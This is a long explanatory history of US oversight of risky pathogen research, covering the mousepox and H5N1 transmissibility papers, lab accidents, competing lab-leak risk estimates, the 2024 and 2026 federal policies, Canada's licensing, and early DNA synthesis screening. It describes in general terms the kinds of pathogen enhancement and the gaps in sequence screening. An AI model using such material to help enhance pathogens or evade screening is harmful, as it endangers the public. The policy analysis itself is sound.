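NIH considered more than 200 comments before it wrote the draft, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The formal comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH does not appear to have published a final policy by the start of December 2026. The new rules would take effect six months after the final version, so laboratories will probably work under the old guidelines until at least mid-2027.

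## 2001–2019: Experiments that made pathogens more dangerous

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian scientists who wanted to control wild mice with a virus that would spread among them and make them infertile. They altered the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, and the new version turned out to be much deadlier than the original. It killed 60% of infected mice, even in a breed that normally resists the disease, and it also killed mice that vaccination had fully protected against ordinary mousepox.

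The scientists had consulted colleagues about whether to publish. The journal's reviewers and editors raised no concerns about misuse. Critics later said the paper could help terrorists develop a smallpox virus that could overcome the vaccine, but the editor reviewed the decision to publish and stood by it.

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, officials said the attacker was most likely a microbiologist based in the United States, which damaged public trust in scientists. The FBI eventually blamed an anthrax researcher at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him.

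Congress reacted quickly, and by June 2002 it had passed laws requiring laboratories to register the most dangerous pathogens, called "select agents", keep them secure and deny certain people access to them. These laws controlled who could possess a pathogen but did little to regulate how a registered scientist could modify it, which was the issue the mousepox paper had raised.

### Seven kinds of experiment

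The National Academies gave that question to a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report. The committee found that no body anywhere had the authority or the responsibility to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse before it began. It proposed reviewing any experiment that would:

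- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe dangerous
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- make a microbe or toxin usable as a weapon

The list was meant to prompt a review, not a ban. The committee thought the mousepox team had been right to do and publish its work, because earlier papers had already described the techniques and pointed towards the result, and other scientists needed to know that a virus could overcome vaccination.

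Under the Fink committee's plan, local biosafety committees, which NIH had required since it issued rules after Asilomar, would review each proposal first. They would pass difficult cases to a national committee at NIH and, if necessary, to the agency's director. The Fink committee wanted this review to happen before the research began because scientists often discuss their results at conferences long before they submit a paper. It left decisions about publication to the journals because it feared that vague secrecy rules would drive scientists away from research on defences against biological attack. It also warned that American controls would offer little protection unless other countries adopted them.

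The government took up the easiest recommendation in March 2004, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board had up to 25 voting members from biology, law, security and related fields, and it could only give advice. In 2005 the department asked it about a paper describing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. The board agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Researchers had already reconstructed the virus, so the board could influence only what they published about it.

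By April 2007, the board had approved an outline of an oversight system and draft criteria for spotting worrying research, but had not formally submitted them to the department (Shea, 2007, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*). The board published its proposed system that summer, but the government did not adopt a policy for almost five more years.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that by 2011 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them had caught it from birds, because the virus rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a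 different method. NIH had helped fund both experiments. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that the mutations in Fouchier's virus had all been found in natural strains, though not all in the same one, so natural strains might already have been evolving toward a similar virus.

Both experiments were of types on the Fink committee's list, but no American rule had required anyone to review them for misuse before they began. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

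In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on such experiments to give governments time to discuss them, but the moratorium lasted a year. In February, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization, mainly influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full.

The NSABB reversed its advice at the end of March after reading revised versions of the papers. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had by then made clear that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died, which some members had not understood from his first version. Officials had also found no workable way to share the missing details only with the scientists who needed them. The journals published both papers within three months.

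While the board was meeting, the government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern". Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, identify any that involved seven types of experiment, and agree on precautions with the researchers. Most of the seven types resembled those in the Fink report. A second policy, in September 2014, made universities responsible for overseeing their own work. Universities that failed to keep the government informed could lose funding, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*.

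### What the experiments were for

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments expected them to improve surveillance. If scientists know which mutations help bird flu spread between mammals, they can look for those mutations in samples from farms and hospitals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent teams to Cambodia after finding such mutations in H5N1 viruses there. Health officials could also use the findings to choose which strains to make vaccines against before a pandemic begins. Some experts had also doubted that H5N1 could ever spread easily between mammals, and only an experiment could settle the question.

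Two of the best-known critics were Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security in Baltimore. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they replied that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes, so a list drawn from one strain can mislead people about another. One mutation that specialists regarded as a warning sign appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but made it neither deadlier nor more contagious. Nobody has identified a pandemic influenza strain before its pandemic started, so there is no evidence that watching for these mutations improves predictions.

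They also think supporters compare the research with the wrong alternative. If funders refused this work, the money would go to other projects, such as a vaccine against all types of influenza or safer studies of how the virus spreads. The experiments would therefore have to offer enough extra benefit over those projects to justify their unusual risk.

The trip to Cambodia shows that officials used the research, but nobody knows whether Cambodia was the right place to go. The experiments provided strong evidence that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but several countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine by then, and Lipsitch and Inglesby found no sign that those countries changed their preparations afterwards.

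### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria they believed were dead to less secure laboratories. Dozens of workers might have breathed in spores, although none fell ill. In July the agency disclosed that it had also sent out samples of a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1. That month a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus.

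None of these accidents involved a pathogen that anybody had made more dangerous, but they embarrassed the agencies that were supposed to be the most careful. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. The government asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily, and an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

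NIH first sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The number of paused projects is usually given as 21, as in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH later exempted ten of the 21.

### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the government to use the pause to measure the risk, and they published a rough calculation to show how. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories working with select agents reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment. The laboratories had operated for a combined 2,044 years, so the chance of an infection was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In simple models, between 5% and 60% of such infections would start a pandemic if the virus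 spread easily between people. Past influenza pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby applied that range to a population of about 7 billion. They assumed that 1% of infected people would die if the virus was much weakened, and 60% if it was as deadly as H5N1 then appeared to be.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
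| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Average deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

The last row multiplies the two above it. It is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a very few that are catastrophic. The high figure is more than a thousand times the low one, mostly because it is uncertain how deadly the virus would be.

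These totals differ slightly from the published ones. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, but their own inputs give a minimum of 17 million. Their published average of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year also requires a pandemic death toll of about 20 million, so the 2 million figure is probably a misprint. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, repeats the 2 million figure.

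They then used a second set of records, from the laboratories of one NIH institute, where workers had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, which implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of causing a pandemic per worker per year.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) started from the same 2004–2010 reports and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. His staff worked through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and in pairs when they handled animals. They were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. He assigned each precaution a factor by which it reduced the risk, then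 multiplied the factors together.

His highest estimate is about 40 million times lower than the 0.12% in the table. The gap breaks down like this:

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| Counts only virus infections, and counts workers (ten in his laboratory) instead of laboratories | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and other extra protection | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 |
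| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people than pandemic influenza | 2 |
| All together | About 40 million |

The two factors of 100 matter most. Without them, Fouchier's answer would be about once in 3 million years. He had some evidence that vaccines and drugs reduce the amount of virus a person gives off, but no data on how well quarantine would work in his laboratory. He acknowledged that the factor of 10 was also an assumption.

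In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged nearly every row. By a standard statistical rule, zero virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. Viruses had infected workers in high-containment laboratories in several other countries. (SARS escaped from one in Beijing in 2004 and spread to people outside it, one of whom died.) Workers in the American records often had vaccines and prompt treatment already, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccines and drugs might make an infected worker five to eight times less contagious, if somebody noticed the infection in time.

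That condition exposes the biggest flaw in Fouchier's calculation. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on noticing the exposure, so if staff miss it, both fail. Common-cause failures of this kind also complicated estimates of reactor risk. Suppose that staff miss one exposure in ten, and that vaccination doesn't make the people infected in those cases any less contagious. If all Fouchier's other numbers are right, the risk from missed exposures alone is about once in 7 million years, some 5,000 times his estimate. That risk is still small, but a single plausible failure he left out would outweigh all the accidents he did consider, so his figure of 33 billion years can't be taken literally.

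In the CDC's anthrax and influenza accidents, and again with Ebola that December, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was safe. The vaccines, safety cabinets and quarantine rules at that laboratory can't protect people at another one who don't know what they have received.

Fouchier's objection to using an average was stronger, because risk varies between laboratories and his was better equipped than most in the American records. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the extra protection should count for something and left impartial assessors to decide how much. They had also acknowledged in 2014 that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people.

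Fouchier argued that his virus would probably spread poorly in people and kill far fewer than 60% of them. His critics reminded him that in 2011 he had called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". None of the six ferrets infected through the air died, but that is too few animals to settle the matter, since the true death rate could be as high as 46%.

The argument also weakens the case for doing the experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, but health officials who relied on the ferret results would be focusing on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier can reasonably say that the experiments would still teach scientists how influenza travels through the air, but it is much harder for him to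 claim that they predict the next pandemic.

Fouchier also noted that natural influenza pandemics come about every 30 years, or a chance of roughly 3% a year. Ten laboratories doing this work would add between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points a year, according to the critics' figures. If a pandemic from a laboratory were as bad as a natural one, the research would have to cut the harm from natural pandemics by about 3% to break even at the low figure, and by more than a third at the high one. A 3% reduction is conceivable, but a third seems out of reach for research whose practical benefits are so uncertain.

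NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a much longer study, which it completed in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises its results as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a global pandemic, with deliberate misuse adding about as much again. This national estimate is lower than the critics' figures for a single laboratory imply, but at least hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory. The fifty-fold range reflects how little anyone knew about laboratory accidents, since no agency collects records of them in one place. The study was still a much better basis for a decision than either side's first attempt, because the firm did not carry out the experiments and had not campaigned against them.

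### The 2017 review framework

The government had hoped to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but it took three years and two months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS announced its framework on 19 December that year, the day NIH lifted the pause.

Under the framework, a panel of experts had to weigh the safety, benefits and ethics of any proposal to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before HHS would fund it. The term covered pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent (BioCentury, *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research*, 2017). Unlike the Fink committee's list, it focused on this combination, which could cause a pandemic. Experts welcomed the framework but told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that it left open how researchers should publish their results (*Feds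 lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

The framework had a narrow scope. The Congressional Research Service found that HHS was the only department to set up such a review. The review covered only work that HHS might fund, while about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The panel saw only the proposals that a funding agency referred to it, and the department had reviewed three projects by 2021. Two were influenza projects, one in Kawaoka's laboratory and one in Fouchier's. HHS approved both without an announcement, and the public learned of the approvals from a news report in *Science* in February 2019. The department would not release the panel's reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel had used the risk estimates.

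### Foreseen in 2004

By 2017 the United States had several layers of rules, each of which followed an event that had alarmed officials:

| Rule | Trigger | Lag | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select-agent law, June 2002 | Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | 8 months | Possession of listed pathogens |
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | H5N1 experiments, September 2011 | 6 months | Federally funded work on 15 agents |
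| Funding pause, October 2014 | CDC accidents, June and July 2014 | 4 months | New federal money for work on three kinds of virus |
| HHS framework, December 2017 | The same accidents | 3½ years | HHS money for enhanced pandemic pathogens |

The lags are mostly short, but they overstate how quickly the government acted. Seven years before Fouchier spoke in Malta, the Fink committee had described the H5N1 experiments in general terms, as work that would make a pathogen spread more easily or infect new species. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against such research, points out that most of the committee's categories of experiment reappear in the funding ban of July 2026.

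A review in 2009 or 2010 might not have stopped the experiments. The Fink committee had defended the mousepox work, and the NSABB had unanimously supported publishing the 1918 influenza paper. But reviewers could have asked for safer methods, stronger containment or a publication plan before the virus existed. By December 2011, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and the NSABB could only recommend that two journals leave out some details.

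The Fink committee had foreseen that problem too, but it lacked a funder willing to make review a condition of its grants, as NIH had done for gene splicing in 1976. Leading biologists had asked for restrictions on their own work in the 1970s, whereas most of the pressure after 2004 came from security specialists. Nobody had stopped work in the meantime, and the government could leave the proposal with an advisory board without immediate consequences.

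The eventual rules let HHS refuse to fund work on a virus that could cause a pandemic, but they did not cover work funded by companies or foreign governments. They also could not undo the publication of the two H5N1 papers, which anyone can still read.

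## 2020–2026: From reviewing risky pathogen research to refusing to fund it

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity began rethinking the American rules on dangerous pathogen research in January 2020. It soon had to stop because its members were needed for COVID-19 research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). The disease first appeared in Wuhan, China, and has killed about seven million people by official counts. By the time the board resumed its review, many people suspected that pathogen research had caused the pandemic.

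### Two explanations for COVID-19

According to one hypothesis, the virus passed from bats to people, probably through another animal on sale at a Wuhan market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked or shopped at the market or lived near it. Investigators also found traces of the virus at stalls where they found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and doctors at first looked for patients with links to the market, which may have made early cases seem more closely tied to it than they were.

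The other hypothesis is a laboratory accident, most likely at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and experimented on related bat viruses. In 2018 the institute was a partner in an unsuccessful application for American funding to modify such viruses. But nobody has shown that the institute had the COVID-19 virus, or a relative close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak. Even if there was an accident, it may not have involved gain-of-function research, since a worker could have caught an unmodified virus from a bat sample.

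Official bodies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested. Four American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural origin in 2023, with low confidence. The FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, and the CIA joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence. Since April 2025 the White House has presented the laboratory leak as fact, which goes well beyond what the agencies claimed. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 specialists put the probability of a natural origin at 77% on average, and that of a research accident at 21%.

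Early attempts to settle the question made the dispute more bitter. In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", although some were less certain in private. *NIH Targets Fauci’s Secret Role In Lab Leak Cover-Up Paper* (Watson, 2026), a partisan account, reports that in November 2026 NIH director Jay Bhattacharya asked the journal to investigate whether senior officials had helped shape the paper without being acknowledged.

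NIH had also paid for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan institute. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) calls it gain-of-function work that continued through the 2014 funding pause and never went to the HHS review panel. NIH has maintained that the work did not meet the definitions in its rules. Either the rules were narrower than many people had assumed, or NIH had failed to apply them. Critics could therefore argue for a broader definition and for reviewers outside the funding agency, whatever the origin of COVID-19.

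A suspected accident can justify new rules without proof. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should still attribute 700,000 deaths to laboratories in expectation. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, argued in the *New York Times* in August 2026 that pathogen research needs stricter regulation whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. According to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, she cited about 300 known infections of laboratory workers between 2000 and 2021. She also noted that the number of laboratories at the highest containment level had risen from at least 13 in 1999 to at least 53.

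Regulators can learn much less from an unproven accident. After Three Mile Island, engineers knew which valve had stuck and what the operators had misread. Nobody knows whether a laboratory accident in Wuhan caused the COVID-19 pandemic, so the pandemic created pressure for new rules without showing which precautions, if any, had failed.

### The 2024 policy

The 2017 framework applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent. COVID-19 kills a small share of infected people, so work on a similar virus might have escaped review. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board wanted to include pathogens with lower fatality rates and was also discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. In early 2023, the board approved a final report that recommended reviewing work on pathogens that were only moderately contagious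 or moderately virulent, if they could still pose a severe threat to public health.

On 6 May 2024 the White House merged the separate policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. The merged policy's first category covered certain experiments on a long list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The second covered research that scientists could reasonably expect to give any pathogen pandemic potential, whether or not the pathogen was on the list. Projects in the second category needed approval from a federal department.

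People on both sides of the dispute were fairly happy with the policy. Inglesby called it "a very big step forward", and Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology thought it struck a good balance, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2024). The rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that scientists had feared would complicate work on cold viruses. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

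Britschgi points out, however, that funding agencies would still have decided which projects needed the stricter review. That had also been a weakness of the 2017 framework.

### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspended such research elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

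Within two days, NIH stopped considering new grants for this kind of research, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing ones. In July it suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report that Huxiu republished in Chinese. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists don't normally consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. NIH also halted some antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly.

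Almost none of the 40 projects involved viruses, even though viruses had been the main reason for the order. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of the research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had not reported their projects and that dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu met the order's definition. This is an opponent's accusation, but the list looks strange for a policy meant to prevent another COVID-19. The order's broad definition does little good if the staff who apply it can leave out the most dangerous work.

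The White House missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the new policy by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, another Rutgers critic, had reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go in August. He saw no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had witnessed were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the review on national security grounds.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

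The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the riskiest projects. Earlier policies had sent such projects to reviewers, who could approve them. The White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July.

It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of these outcomes:

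- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, a theoretical kind of synthetic microbe
- weakening people's immunity to the agent or the protection a vaccine gives
- helping the agent resist useful treatments or evade detection
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
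- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals and trade losses that damage agriculture.

A project counts as "potential" dangerous research if it merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes, with similar consequences. Scientists must identify these projects themselves and assess the risks with a committee at their institution. A single government-wide review body then decides whether to recommend funding. It can do so only if it concludes that the work won't cross into the prohibited category. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, but projects critical to national security can get a faster one, within 30 days.

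The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. This is an improvement on the old HHS panel. Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funders could no longer assess their own work. But calling the body "independent" overstates the change, because the funding agencies will set it up, government officials will sit on it, and the agencies will make the final funding decisions. Chan wants a separate regulator with binding authority.

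The rules on foreign research are less selective. Federal agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, even a harmless study of rice genetics. In other countries, agencies must check that laboratories doing potentially threatening work meet American safety standards. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy but noted that it did not list the countries of concern. The list was due in a separate document within 120 days.

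Computer work is mostly exempt. Scientists can use federal money to design a dangerous organism on a computer if no country or institution of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once somebody proposes to make the organism. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary research, but a published design could help someone who doesn't need federal money. The White House will convene a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban using AI in hazardous projects.

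Scientists who discover that their work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A violation can cost them or their institution its current federal funding and make them ineligible for new life sciences money for up to five years. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times what it lost to a false certification.

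These penalties depend on federal money. A university that receives it must report dangerous work that others pay for, but the policy does not forbid that work. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation.

### From a list of pathogens to a test of consequences

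The 2012 dual-use policy applied to 15 agents. Neither mousepox nor the original SARS virus was among them, so the policy would not have covered the Australian mousepox experiment that alarmed people in 2001. The 2024 policy had a longer list and a separate test for pandemic pathogens. The new policy has no list, and experiments are assessed by what they could cause, whatever the organism.

Consider an invented virus that infects one kind of wild animal, makes it mildly ill and appears on no list. A scientist wants to study how it enters cells. The experiment might produce a version that infects farm animals, which could cause an expensive epidemic. Under the 2012 policy the scientist has only to look up the virus and finds that the project needs no special review. Under the 2026 policy the answer depends on a forecast:

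| Chance that the virus gains a new host | 2012 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment aims for this | No special review | Prohibited |
| "Substantial risk" | No special review | Prohibited |
| Lower, but "non-trivial" | No special review | Independent review |
| Possible but "highly unlikely" | No special review | Allowed without independent review |

The 2026 results assume that an epidemic in farm animals would be serious enough to count. If the new version spread poorly or did little harm, the project would pass in every row.

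The consequence test is better than a list at catching new dangers, because a list can't include a pathogen that nobody knows about. But it is much harder to apply. Suppose three experts put the chance that a project would enable a pathogen to infect a new host at 1%, 5% and 20%. The policy sets no threshold for a "non-trivial" or "substantial" chance, so one expert could reasonably let the project proceed, another could send it for review, and the third could prohibit it. They might also disagree about how much damage an epidemic would do.

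A list of pathogens would require no judgement but would miss this case. A compromise would be to keep the broad test and publish worked examples with rough probabilities, so that laboratories reach similar answers. The agencies could still add these examples to their guidance.

### Objections from both sides

Lipsitch had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade and had cautiously supported the 2025 order, but he was less pleased with the resulting policy. He said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could end up applying it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, was more critical in *Science*. She thinks the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research, and she points out that they often run experiments because they can't predict the results.

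Parts of the policy are confusing. It allows funding for "potential" dangerous research if the scientists have an approved plan for reducing the risk, but its definition of that plan states that it is not a way to allow such research. The policy also directs scientists to weigh the benefits of new medicines against possible harm, but does not specify whether a large benefit can make an otherwise prohibited project eligible for funding.

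These judgements are difficult for tuberculosis research. The suspended projects seem unlikely to start a pandemic, and delaying them does harm because the disease already kills more than a million people a year. But researchers often study antibiotic resistance, and a strain that resisted the main antibiotics would be more dangerous than an ordinary one. A sensible reviewer would ask whether an experiment creates a kind of resistance not already found in patients. Asking that about each project would be better than suspending a large group of them for more than a year.

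Other critics worry about losing the ability to prepare for outbreaks. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiology society said that stopping research in several of the broad categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Segal, who had praised the 2024 policy, said the government should invest in safer laboratories and better training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, said that hospitals need scientists to keep studying the most dangerous pathogens.

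The government answers that most of this research can continue. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy is not intended to stop scientists from doing or publishing basic research and does not prohibit medicines and vaccines against bioterrorism. It also says that one clear standard has replaced several complicated and subjective ones. When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya said that dangerous gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics".

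The H5N1 experiments partly support Bhattacharya's argument, since their practical value was hard to demonstrate. But his argument applies to a small group of experiments, while the policy requires institutions to check all their life sciences research. Scientists must also certify their projects' risks and could lose five years of funding for getting them wrong, even if the government says it does not intend to block useful work. Cautious universities may therefore abandon projects that the review body would have approved.

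### Canada licenses laboratories, whoever pays

Canada controls dangerous pathogens through the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in December 2015. Handling most microbes that cause human disease requires a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, for companies as well as universities. Applicants who plan research must explain how they will manage its risks, including the risk of misuse. Inspectors can visit laboratories, and courts can fine or imprison people who break the law.

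American law already restricts who can possess select agents, even in private laboratories, but the July 2026 policy can't stop a company from modifying a pathogen with its own money. Canada's licensing system lets officials intervene in such work. But Canada has no general ban on experiments like those the United States now refuses to fund, so much depends on how strictly officials use their powers. Canada's regulator also has its own conflict of interest, because it runs a maximum-containment laboratory in Winnipeg.

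### The guidance due in November 2026

The American policy sets two different deadlines for the guidance that agencies must give laboratories. One section allows 180 days and another 120. Counted from the day the White House approved the policy, these deadlines fall on 16 January 2027 and 17 November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) used the shorter one. It also said that agencies had 90 days, until October 2026, to set up the review body.

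NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by the start of December 2026, and it is unclear whether the review body has begun work. The policy keeps the 2025 suspension in place until both are ready. Universities have only until January to set up their own review committees and train their researchers, which will be difficult if they don't know how the agencies interpret "substantial risk".

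Most of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in July 2025 have therefore probably been on hold for about 17 months, and NIH has since paused at least a few more.

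## 2002–2026: Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made a working poliovirus without starting from a virus. The researchers took the virus's genetic sequence, about 7,500 letters long, from a public database and bought the DNA from a company. Rules attached to federal research money can't stop someone from privately making a more dangerous virus the same way. But that person would probably still have to buy the DNA, and the seller could refuse.

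### From a text file to a molecule

DNA and RNA are chains of nucleotides, chemical units that biologists write as letters. Customers order DNA by sending a supplier a file of these letters. It is too late to control the files, because the sequences of many dangerous pathogens are public. A report by the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) describes the danger that someone could build a virus from its sequence, which laws that restrict access to samples can't prevent. But making long, accurate DNA takes specialised equipment, and most laboratories buy theirs from a fairly small number of companies. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls these suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

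A supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known genes and flags the order if it matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Vaccine developers need such genes too, so a match alone doesn't mean the supplier should refuse the order. Staff look into who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA.

Matching works only for sequences that resemble something already on a list. Whether a sequence is harmful depends on what it does in a living thing, and two quite different sequences can have the same effect. A harmful gene from an unlisted organism, or one designed from scratch, may therefore match nothing. This is hard to fix because biologists can't yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

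Checking customers has a different weakness, because people with legitimate jobs can misuse what they order. The FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a researcher at an Army laboratory, and somebody with his job would probably have passed a customer check. A record of his orders might at least have helped investigators afterwards.

### Companies begin to screen

Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* treats this as an early warning, but notes that buying parts of a pathogen is only one step in a difficult task. Also in 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for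 Biosecurity recommended that the government write screening guidelines. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards.

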